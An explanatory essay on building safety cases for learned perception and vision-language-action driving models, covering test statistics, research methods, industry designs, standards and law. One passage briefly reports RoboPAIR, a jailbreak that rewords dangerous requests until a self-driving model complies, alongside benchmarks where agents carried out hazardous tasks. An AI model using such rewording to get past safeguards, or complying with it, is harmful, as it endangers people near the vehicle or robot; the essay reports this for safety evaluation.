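A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "turn left at the lights" and returns a driving path. It combines the vision encoder and language model of a VLM with an action decoder, which turns the language model's internal values into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026), a survey of robots as well as cars, describes three kinds of decoder. The first generates movements one token at a time, like words. The second calculates all the numbers for a movement in one pass, and the third starts from random noise and reshapes it into a movement. Most VLAs learn by imitation. Training makes the action that a human demonstrator took more probable, given the images and the instruction.

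Nothing in this training requires the model to list the objects in the street, so a requirement on a detector has no output to apply to. The risk budget also loses a step, because testers can't measure a pattern of misses separately from the crashes it causes:

share for a scenario ≥ P(scenario) × P(crash, given the scenario)

In the stopped-car example, testers therefore can't use the 4.9% limit on missed frames. They need direct evidence of the crash rate, which takes almost ten million encounters without a crash.

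Testers also learn less from each image. A detector should report a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, so a test can check whether it does. But the correct path for a driving model may be the same with or without the pedestrian, in which case choosing that path isn't evidence that the model detected anyone.

### Are readable outputs evidence of what the model used?

Some joint models still produce an object list. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data and produces both learned features and a readable list of objects. A decoder uses this output to generate the path. Waymo trains the encoder and decoder together, so a bad path leads to changes in the encoder too. Alpamayo, a driving VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA, outputs a path and a "causal trace", a text that gives reasons for the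 path.

Testers can score such an object list as they would a detector's, but the score's relevance to the driving depends on how the list is used. A conventional planner receives only the list, whereas the decoder in Waymo's design also receives the features. The model could therefore list a pedestrian but generate a path from features that give the pedestrian little weight, or omit the pedestrian from the list and still steer around them.

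Something similar happens in robots. AgentSafe, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the agents it tested recognised a hazard but still planned an unsafe action.

Testers can check whether the path depends on the pedestrian by removing only the pedestrian from a recorded scene and comparing the two paths. If the paths are the same where they should differ, the model wasn't using the pedestrian, even if the pedestrian was on its list. Testers can check a written reason by changing the text before the model generates the path and seeing whether the path changes. The robot benchmark ICBench applies a similar test to instructions, keeping the scene fixed and contradicting the original command. Motional, another developer of automated vehicles, has worked with MIT on a network that makes a driving network's computation easier to interpret.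 A safety case that relied on such an interpretation would need the same kind of test.

A separate program can also compare the proposed path with the object list and reject any path that runs through a listed object. For this check, the list only has to be correct, whether or not the model used it to choose the path, and engineers can again set a limit on its misses. The weakness is that the list and the path come from the same encoder. If the encoder misses a pedestrian in the glare, the path may run through the pedestrian, and the program won't reject it because the pedestrian isn't on the list.

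### RAISE: a safety case for SimLingo

SimLingo is a VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its only sensor, follows a user's instructions and comments on the drive. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues built a safety case for it with a method they call RAISE (*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, 2026).

RAISE begins with the usual automotive hazard analysis. Yu and colleagues list five functions of SimLingo: processing camera information properly, reaching the destination, commenting on the drive, aligning the "action space", and rejecting dangerous instructions. They work out how each function could fail and what would happen in nine scenarios, such as overtaking, reversing or standing at an intersection. Then they rate the risk of each hazard. Their extension adds "safe events", which have no risk rating and describe what should happen when the user gives a safe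 instruction in one of those scenarios.

The analysis leads to two argument templates in Goal Structuring Notation. "Reject Instruction" is for arguing, scenario by scenario, that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and "Accept Adequate Instructions" is for arguing that it carries out safe ones. The case needs both, since a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues justify the second by the need to reach the destination without collecting too many penalty points, a reason based on simulator scoring. A better reason on a real road is that a passenger may shout "stop" because of a child the camera has missed.

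RAISE searches the system's existing documents for evidence to support each of the lowest goals. Yu and colleagues describe no new tests of SimLingo, so their case mostly sets out what somebody would have to prove. The amount of testing is manageable. To show that the car accepts fewer than 1% of dangerous instructions in each of the nine scenarios, testers need to give it about 300 independent dangerous instructions per scenario, or about 2,700 in total, and the car has to refuse them all.

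Two results give good reason to run such a test before believing the claim. Li and colleagues describe SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks on which the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of the openly hazardous ones. Deliberate attacks are even harder to resist. RoboPAIR, a program that keeps rewording a dangerous request until the model complies, succeeded in every attempt against a self-driving language model. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work.

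RAISE divides the system by function and scenario, which suits a joint model. Testers don't need to know anything about the network to see whether the car turned into traffic. But the functions depend on each other. "Turn left" is safe on an empty road and dangerous in front of an oncoming lorry, so SimLingo can refuse it at the right moment only if it perceives the lorry. If the car turns in front of the lorry, the model may have failed to perceive it, or may have perceived it and obeyed anyway. The first error belongs under "processes camera information properly" and the second under "rejects dangerous instructions". A tester who sees only the car's path can't tell which of the two goals failed.

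The goal about camera information repeats the old claim about a detector, but this system has no detector. The encoder outputs only features, so there is no measure for "properly". Good driving scores can't provide one, because the goal is supposed to help explain why the driving is safe. Engineers could replace the goal with one based on paired tests, in which the car gets the same instruction at the same junction with and without a lorry, and must wait if the lorry is there and turn if it isn't. A failure still wouldn't reveal its cause, but engineers could at least test whether the car meets the goal.

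### VLM-CASE: letting a model set the limits

Another option is to keep the large model away from the steering wheel. In Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, a VLM judges the road conditions and a conventional controller drives within limits that depend on those judgements. It works like this:

1. Every two seconds, the VLM receives an image from the front camera and chooses one label each for the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather, the time of day and the artificial lighting.
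2. A fixed table turns the surface label into a friction coefficient: 0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow. The other labels give a visibility score between 0 and 1.
3. These two numbers set the safety limits. Braking and cornering together may not use more grip than the road offers, and the gap to the car ahead grows as friction or visibility falls.
4. Twenty times a second, the controller picks the best steering and acceleration within the limits.

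The limit on grip is:

√(braking² + cornering²) ≤ friction × g

Both terms on the left are accelerations, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A car that brakes hard in a curve therefore has less grip left for steering. Friction also determines the braking distance, which is v² ÷ (2 × friction × g). At 60 km/h, this is about 18 metres on a dry road and 71 metres on snow.

Yang and colleagues tested the system in CARLA against three other controllers. One had no such limits. In another, VLM-MPC, a VLM adjusted the driving style, such as speed and headway, but not the safety limits. The third had the full set of limits, fixed at the values for a dry road and perfect visibility. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, with 18 runs behind each figure:

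| Situation | No limits | VLM-MPC | Fixed limits | VLM-CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard, dry road | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Car ahead brakes hard, wet road, rainy night | 50 | 78 | 94 | 100 |
| Car ahead brakes hard, snow | 6 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No car ahead, snow | 33 | not tested | 33 | 100 |

VLM-CASE completed all its other runs too. But the 36 runs on snow would be too few to rule out an 8% failure rate even if they were independent, and they cover only 12 scenarios, which the team ran three times each.

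The formal guarantee keeps the controller within its limits whatever the VLM reports, but it doesn't ensure that the limits are right. If the VLM reports "dry" on snow, the controller plans to stop in 18 metres when it will need 71. Yang and colleagues didn't test wrong labels, but their controller with fixed limits comes close, because it behaves as if the VLM always reported a dry road and a clear view. On snow it left the lane in at least half of the runs. On the wet road it failed in only 1 of 18, so mistaking wet for dry seems far less dangerous than mistaking snow for dry.

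This makes it possible to write a contract requiring that the friction the VLM reports never exceed the true friction. A similar condition applies to visibility. Because the VLM's answers come from a closed list, testers can measure how often it violates the contract. After fine-tuning, the VLM identified the surface correctly in 99.4% of 1,056 test images, which leaves six errors. The safety case would need to state how many of those six overestimated friction. It would also need results on images from real roads, since the test images came from the same simulator as the training images. The list also has no label for ice, which may look like a wet road.

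Timing also needs a requirement. The VLM takes 1.2 seconds to answer and gets a new image every two seconds, so the label in use can be more than three seconds old. A car at 90 km/h covers about 80 metres in that time. Each test used one kind of surface throughout, so no car drove from a dry road onto snow.

Engineers could reduce the harm from a wrong label by also estimating friction from wheel slip and using the lower of the two friction values. The wheel-slip estimate arrives only once the car is on the slippery surface, but it would keep an error from lasting the whole drive. The VLM also doesn't report the distance to the car ahead, which the controller needs, so a real car with this system would still need a detector with its own safety case.

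### What the developers argue

Companies that put joint models on the road have published safety arguments that differ in the role that remains for a component-level safety case.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects designs in which one network goes straight from pixels to steering commands. Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks dangerous ones. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says the company does this because even the best models still hallucinate.

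Waymo hasn't published enough to support its claim that the layer is independent. The layer is itself partly learned, so it isn't a simple checker that engineers can verify completely. Neither of Waymo's two posts specifies where the layer gets its information about the scene, but the 2025 post mentions that the driving model produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, it may miss the same pedestrian that the driving model misses.

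The test tools raise a similar concern. Waymo's driver, the simulator that creates its test scenes, and the AI "Critic" that looks for bad driving all come from the same foundation model. A hazard that this model represents badly might be missing from both the simulated scenes and the Critic's reports, though real driving can still expose it.

Suppose the driving model proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours, and the car may follow such a path at most once in 10 million hours. The layer then has to block 999 out of 1,000. To show that it does, testers need to see it block about 3,000 dangerous paths without a miss. Waiting for the driving model to produce that many would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole car directly. Testers can save nearly all of that time by drawing dangerous paths into recorded scenes, for example through a pedestrian. But in most of those scenes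 the pedestrian is easy to see, while the driving model's own mistakes probably come mostly from scenes where perception is hard.

**Redundant conventional perception.** Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's lead researcher on automated vehicles, said in a company announcement that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software therefore runs the end-to-end model, Alpamayo, beside a conventional, safety-certified perception and planning stack. In a diagram in a product brief from NVIDIA (2025), guardrails check Alpamayo's plan, and the car follows either the validated plan or a fallback plan. According to NVIDIA, the guardrails are deterministic and rule-based, and include automatic emergency braking.

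This design best supports a component case. The conventional detector outputs an object list, so engineers can define a miss rate, a contract and a test set for it. They can then argue that the guardrails will receive the objects they need, but not that the end-to-end model drives well. The case is weakest where the end-to-end model is most useful. If both systems fail to recognise an overturned lorry, the guardrails won't stop the car. If the end-to-end model correctly crosses a solid line to get around a fallen tree, a rigid rule may reject the plan.

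*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, gives a requirement of this kind as an illustration. The car may have at most one camera error about obstacles that matter for a lane change in 10,000 hours, which testers can demonstrate with 30,000 hours of error-free driving. For the whole car, the document considers a rate of one fatal failure in 10 million to 100 million hours. A real safety case would have to connect the two numbers by showing that at most one in 1,000 of those camera errors ends in a death. Even that would reach only the looser end of the range, and it would leave no allowance for fatal failures from other causes.

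**Evidence from whole-system driving.** Before switching to one network, Tesla built its software in modules because that was "so much easier to debug", as its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. On its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its requests for regulatory exemptions, Tesla now bases the overall safety case for its supervised driving system on studies of the whole car. The system covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, and automatic emergency braking activated 74–84% less often than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features on.

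Two billion miles is enough to reveal a large difference from human drivers even in the death rate, since humans would cause about 13 deaths over that distance at the German rate of one per 250 million km. But a person was supervising and could take over, so the figures measure the car and driver together, not what the network would do alone. Waymo's cars drove 200 million miles without a driver, but at an average of 25 mph that is only 8 million hours. Showing that fatal failures occur less than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without one, ideally with a single version of the software.

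A good average can also hide a group of people who are at much higher risk. Topan and colleagues call this "risk transfer" and describe a hypothetical car that is safer than human drivers overall, but whose crashes mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. SMIRK's construction worker shows how a component test can reveal such a problem before anybody is hurt. In fleet data, the problem shows up through crashes, or through near misses if someone sorts them by what the pedestrian was wearing.

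Simulation can supply some of the rare cases. Wayve, a British company that trains one model for the whole driving task, has launched a generative model called GAIA-3. James (2025) describes it in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* as a tool for evaluating end-to-end systems. Because a learned model generates the scenes, the safety case has to show that they are realistic. As one check, Topan and colleagues recommend replaying a real drive in the simulator with the same software and sensor inputs, and measuring where the results differ.

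The table compares these approaches with VLM-CASE:

| Approach | What testers can check separately | What a component case can claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation layer (Waymo) | The layer's verdict on a given path and scene | The layer blocks a stated share of dangerous paths | Whether the layer and the driver miss the same things |
| Conventional stack beside the joint model (NVIDIA) | The object list | The detector's misses stay below a limit | Objects that neither system recognises |
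| Whole-system driving (Tesla) | Nothing inside the model | Nothing about perception | Rare harms, small groups and each new version |
| VLM that sets limits (VLM-CASE) | Labels from a closed list | Reported friction rarely exceeds true friction | Surfaces without a label, and detection of other cars |

If a supplier provides the whole driving model, the component could also be the model itself. Wayve, for example, sells its driving software to carmakers, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. A contract could then guarantee safe paths if the carmaker's sensors and brakes meet stated conditions. That would establish what the supplier and carmaker each guarantee, but the supplier would still face the same ten million encounters.

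### Robots have fewer simple rules

A validation layer for a car can rely on a single rule against collisions, which is nearly always right. A household robot, however, has to touch things all day, and whether a touch is dangerous depends on what the thing is and what happens next. One of the hazardous tasks in SafeAgentBench is to put bread on the stove and turn the stove on. The robot can do that without a collision, so a layer that checks only its movements would approve all of them.

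Evidence from whole tasks is also less reliable than it looks. According to Li and colleagues, the popular robot benchmark LIBERO tests models on almost the same set-ups it trains them on, so success rates above 90% may reflect memorization more than skill. A later version, LIBERO-PRO, changes the objects, their positions and the goals. A safety case for a robot, like one for a detector, needs to show that the test differs from the training in the ways real use will.

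Some researchers look for warning signs inside the model instead. SAFE uses a VLA's internal values to predict when a robot is about to fail at handling an object, and another monitor raises an alarm within a tenth of a second, so the robot can undo its last movement or plan again. Those fallbacks work for a robot arm holding a cup, but a car that has already pulled out in front of a lorry can't undo the manoeuvre, so a monitor for a driving model has to raise the alarm before the car commits to it.

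## Who relies on a component's safety case, and what do standards and regulators require?

When a supplier sells a camera with a trained detector, the carmaker is the first to rely on the detector's safety case, because the case for the whole car builds on it. An approval authority then reviews the carmaker's case. The supplier's engineers may never see the finished car, so they have to write down what they assumed about it.

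### A part for an unknown car

ISO 26262 calls a part of this kind a safety element out of context. The element can be a chip, a piece of software or a complete camera. The handover has five steps:

1. The supplier assumes a use for the part and derives the safety requirements that a carmaker would probably set.
2. The supplier develops and tests the part against those requirements.
3. The carmaker receives the part, the evidence and a list of the assumptions.
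4. The carmaker, as the integrator, compares each assumption with the real car.
5. Where an assumption is wrong, the carmaker changes the car, the supplier changes the part, or they show that the difference doesn't matter.

Here is an invented example. A supplier assumes that the car drives at up to 60 km/h, brakes at 6 m/s² and needs half a second before the brakes take hold. With the speed in metres per second:

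stopping distance = speed × 0.5 + speed² ÷ 12

This gives about 31 metres. The supplier adds a margin and guarantees that the detector will find pedestrians within 40 metres.

A carmaker then puts the camera in a car that drives itself at 90 km/h and needs about 65 metres to stop. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 40 metres, as guaranteed, the car hits the pedestrian at 62 km/h. By the same formula, the car can stop within 40 metres at speeds up to about 68 km/h, so the carmaker could cap its speed there and keep the existing evidence. To go faster, the supplier would have to test the detector at 65 metres, where a pedestrian looks about 60% as tall as at 40. Gauerhof and colleagues' detector did far worse on small figures, so the supplier may also have to retrain the detector.

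A wrong mounting height is harder to notice. A single camera can estimate distance from the point where a pedestrian's feet touch the road in the picture, but the software has to know how high the camera is. On a flat road:

reported distance = true distance × assumed height ÷ actual height

Suppose the software assumes a camera height of 1.5 metres, but the carmaker mounts the camera at 1.2 metres in a low sports car. The software reports a pedestrian at 40 metres as 50 metres away. At 60 km/h, a planner that brakes when the reported distance reaches 31 metres starts braking at a true distance of 25 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at 31 km/h. In a van with the camera at 2 metres, the software reports the same pedestrian as 30 metres away, so the van brakes too early. The detector's box fits the pedestrian perfectly in both vehicles, so a test that scores boxes in the image would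 miss the error.

Correcting the height setting fixes the distance estimate, but it doesn't change what the detector learned. A camera high up in a lorry looks down on people, and if all the training pictures came from cars, nobody knows how well the detector handles that view. The training data can also contain assumptions nobody chose, such as the clothes people wear in SMIRK's pictures. A supplier of a learned part should therefore deliver a description of the data (camera heights, speeds, countries, seasons, types of people) along with the usual list, because the carmaker can't complete step 4 without it.

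### What the standards ask for

| Standard | What developers have to do | What they have to decide themselves |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | Find the function's insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | How much of the permitted risk each component gets |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Write an assurance argument for the AI system, with requirements for the model and its data | Which properties the model needs, and how good is good enough |
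| UL 4600 | Write a safety case for a whole autonomous product and have it independently assessed | The acceptable level of risk and the technical methods |

Under ISO 21448, developers use a general principle to justify how much risk is permitted, then turn that limit into test targets for each class of scenario. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* names four such principles. One requires the new system to be at least as good as what it replaces, and another requires its benefits to outweigh any new risks. Different principles can lead to different limits, and a supplier developing a component out of context has to guess which principle the carmaker will use.

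ISO/PAS 8800 covers the component in more detail. Developers have to link each safety requirement to requirements on the data. If the detector must find pedestrians in glare, a reviewer should be able to trace that to a requirement for pictures with glare, and back again. Developers test the AI system by itself and then check that it meets its safety requirements inside the larger system. They also have to approve a modified AI system again before it goes back into use, so the earlier approval doesn't cover a retrained detector.

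A carmaker can't complete the link to data for a pretrained vision-language model it buys if the provider doesn't disclose the training data. The standard's data documents cover supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning, but not reinforcement learning, which developers often use in the later training of large models.

UL, an American safety organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020 and the third in 2023. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and developers have to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. They also have to define indicators that show whether a claim in the safety case proves false once the product is in use. For a detector, one indicator could be the number of pedestrians per 1,000 km that only the lidar found. A supplier can use UL 4600 for a single component, but the carmaker still has to fit that component's safety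 case into the one for the vehicle.

### Three standards, one feature

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework*, by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, applies the functional-safety, SOTIF and AI standards together to a feature for hands-free driving on motorways. A learned module determines whether the car is on a suitable road. The hazard arises when the car is on a similar road beside a motorway and the module wrongly places it on the motorway. The driver then accepts the offer to go hands-free, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

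The functional-safety analysis rates the hazard's severity and controllability at 2 out of 3 and its exposure at 2 out of 4. This combination is rated QM, so no safety level applies and the hazard drops out of the analysis. The SOTIF analysis gives the same severity and controllability ratings, but the hazard stays in for a closer look because the first screening does not use exposure and keeps any hazard with both values above zero.

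The QM rating results from the low exposure, although the engineers attribute it to the driver, who remains responsible for the car. In their own table, exposure one step higher would give ASIL A. Exposure depends on how often people drive beside motorways, which varies by country, so a supplier can't determine the rating without knowing where the carmaker will sell the car.

The AI standard then leads to nine requirements for the module. One is that it must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours. If the module classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and the 99% requirement alone would allow 1,800 errors. The second limit is therefore 1,800 times stricter, unless an uninterrupted error counts as one false classification. In that case, the module could be wrong for six continuous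 minutes in ten hours and meet both limits.

The paper also mentions a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so at most one in 1,000 of these errors may lead to such an event. The engineers propose measuring this fraction and tightening the requirements until the target is met, but they present the example only as a proof of concept and don't do the calculation. Using all three standards kept the hazard from being overlooked, but the carmaker would still have to make the argument linking classification errors to the target.

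### What the law judges

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Component | Vehicle | Developer's processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but high-risk duties don't apply yet | Yes, though for cars only indirectly | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Not yet in force | Only as evidence in the vehicle's safety case | Yes | Yes |
| Britain's Statement of Safety Principles | Draft | No | Yes, by its behaviour | No, other rules cover these |

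Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can count as high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrows that term. According to its explanatory text, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience don't qualify.

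A provider's intention is a poor guide to what can go wrong. Suppose one company sells a learned camera to keep lift doors from closing on people, and another sells the same camera to shorten waiting times by detecting when everyone has boarded. According to the explanatory text, only the first has a safety function, but an error in either could close the doors on a child. The hands-off feature has the same problem because it is meant as a convenience but can be dangerous if it switches on in the wrong place. According to the same text, the term should also cover systems that could harm people's health and safety, so regulators have some room to include the second camera.

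The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products under EU sectoral law, according to a European Parliament summary. Those products include lifts. Cars, aircraft and trains are on a separate list in the Act, and most of the high-risk duties don't apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take the duties into account when it writes new rules for those sectors. The Act will therefore affect a pedestrian detector in a car mainly through vehicle law.

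The main new vehicle law is the UN regulation on automated driving systems, provisionally number 185. The UN's vehicle-rules forum approved the text in June 2026, but under a notice dated 30 July, contracting parties have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation enters into force when that period ends, around the end of January 2027.

A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and reports from cars in use than on pass-or-fail criteria. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer must argue this with claims and evidence, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes. A parallel UN text for countries that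 don't use type approval, such as the United States, also calls for a safety case, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, the European suppliers' trade body, welcomes the regulation as a clearer path to market for products including perception systems. It also stresses that the rules favour no particular technology. Approval covers the vehicle, so a supplier can't get a detector approved under these rules. The carmaker includes the detector's evidence in its own safety case and has to defend it to the authority.

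The EU's existing type-approval rules also reach suppliers indirectly. A European Commission amendment (2026) requires the manufacturer to use arrangements with other parties to ensure its safety management system meets several of the requirements. The manufacturer would be wise to include in these arrangements the right to see test data and to be told about every retraining.

Britain's draft goes furthest in judging the vehicle by its outward behaviour. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles for deciding whether a car may drive itself, such as obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. The principle closest to perception is that the car should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence suggested extending the principles to the supply chain, but the draft covers only the vehicle and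 its features. The department considers many such matters better suited to other parts of the regulatory framework.

The department also rejected a numerical safety target. Self-driving cars in Britain won't cover enough miles in the next few years to show whether they meet one. The same shortage of evidence led engineers to component testing. ITS UK, an industry association, supports the principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Without these, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a car detects hazards "proactively".

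Component evidence could still be valuable for one principle, that a self-driving car should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. A detector test with separate results for each group can help to show whether the car meets it. The UK government's consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) expects the full regulatory system in the second half of 2027.

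Neither the UN regulation nor the British draft requires a car to have a separate detector, so a company whose car uses one network from camera to steering can apply under the same rules as a company whose car uses a chain of modules. In vehicle law, a component-level safety case is therefore one way to support the safety argument for the whole car. The pressure to write one comes mostly from the standards and from carmakers' contracts with suppliers.

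### Aircraft and trains

In aviation, the authority looks much more closely at the component. Engineers assess the whole aircraft and assign each part a level of rigour according to how much harm its failure could do. For conventional software, they then trace the code back to requirements and check that their tests have run all of it. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) summarises earlier work on why this fails for neural networks. Nobody can trace a trained weight to a requirement, and one random image may run nearly all the code, so full coverage shows very little.

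The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed "learning assurance". In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks applicants for evidence about each step from data requirements to the trained model, and again after engineers install the model on the aircraft's hardware. Applicants also have to show that the model works on data it hasn't seen and that small changes in the input don't disrupt its performance. Much of this resembles AMLAS, but a carmaker may be the only outsider to study a supplier's training records, whereas EASA expects to examine an applicant's records as part of approval. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, so it doesn't fully cover a model that was also trained by reinforcement learning. An industry standard for certifying aeronautical AI, ED-324, was due at the end of 2024 but had not appeared by January 2025.

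Rail has less guidance. According to Thomas and Conrad, the railway software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but doesn't cover how to build or certify it. They expect good data and careful testing can bring a learned component only to the lowest levels of safety integrity. The architecture has to supply the remaining integrity, for example through a conventional checker, a second, different detector, or a comparison with maps. The component's evidence therefore supports a modest claim, and most of the safety argument is about how the system's parts catch each other's errors.

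Developers can strengthen the component's part of the safety case by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small "micro-ODDs", such as a straight track in light rain at dusk. Each micro-ODD gets its own requirements, training data and tests, so a reviewer can see which tests belong to which requirement. This restores some of the traceability that the network lacks.

Targets for trains can also be less strict than for cars. The German research project safe.trAIn considers it appropriate for the perception system to fail in 1% of the cases where it is needed. Thomas and Conrad doubt that human performance is a suitable benchmark without further work, citing a study that found train drivers can prevent only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility.

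Testers could demonstrate the 1% target with about 300 independent obstacles and no misses, and they could stage most of these on a test track. The same obstacles could test two detectors as a pair, so a railway wouldn't need to establish how strongly their errors are correlated. If the target had to hold separately in each of 100 micro-ODDs, testers would need 30,000 obstacles, which is still far fewer than the ten million encounters for the stopped car.
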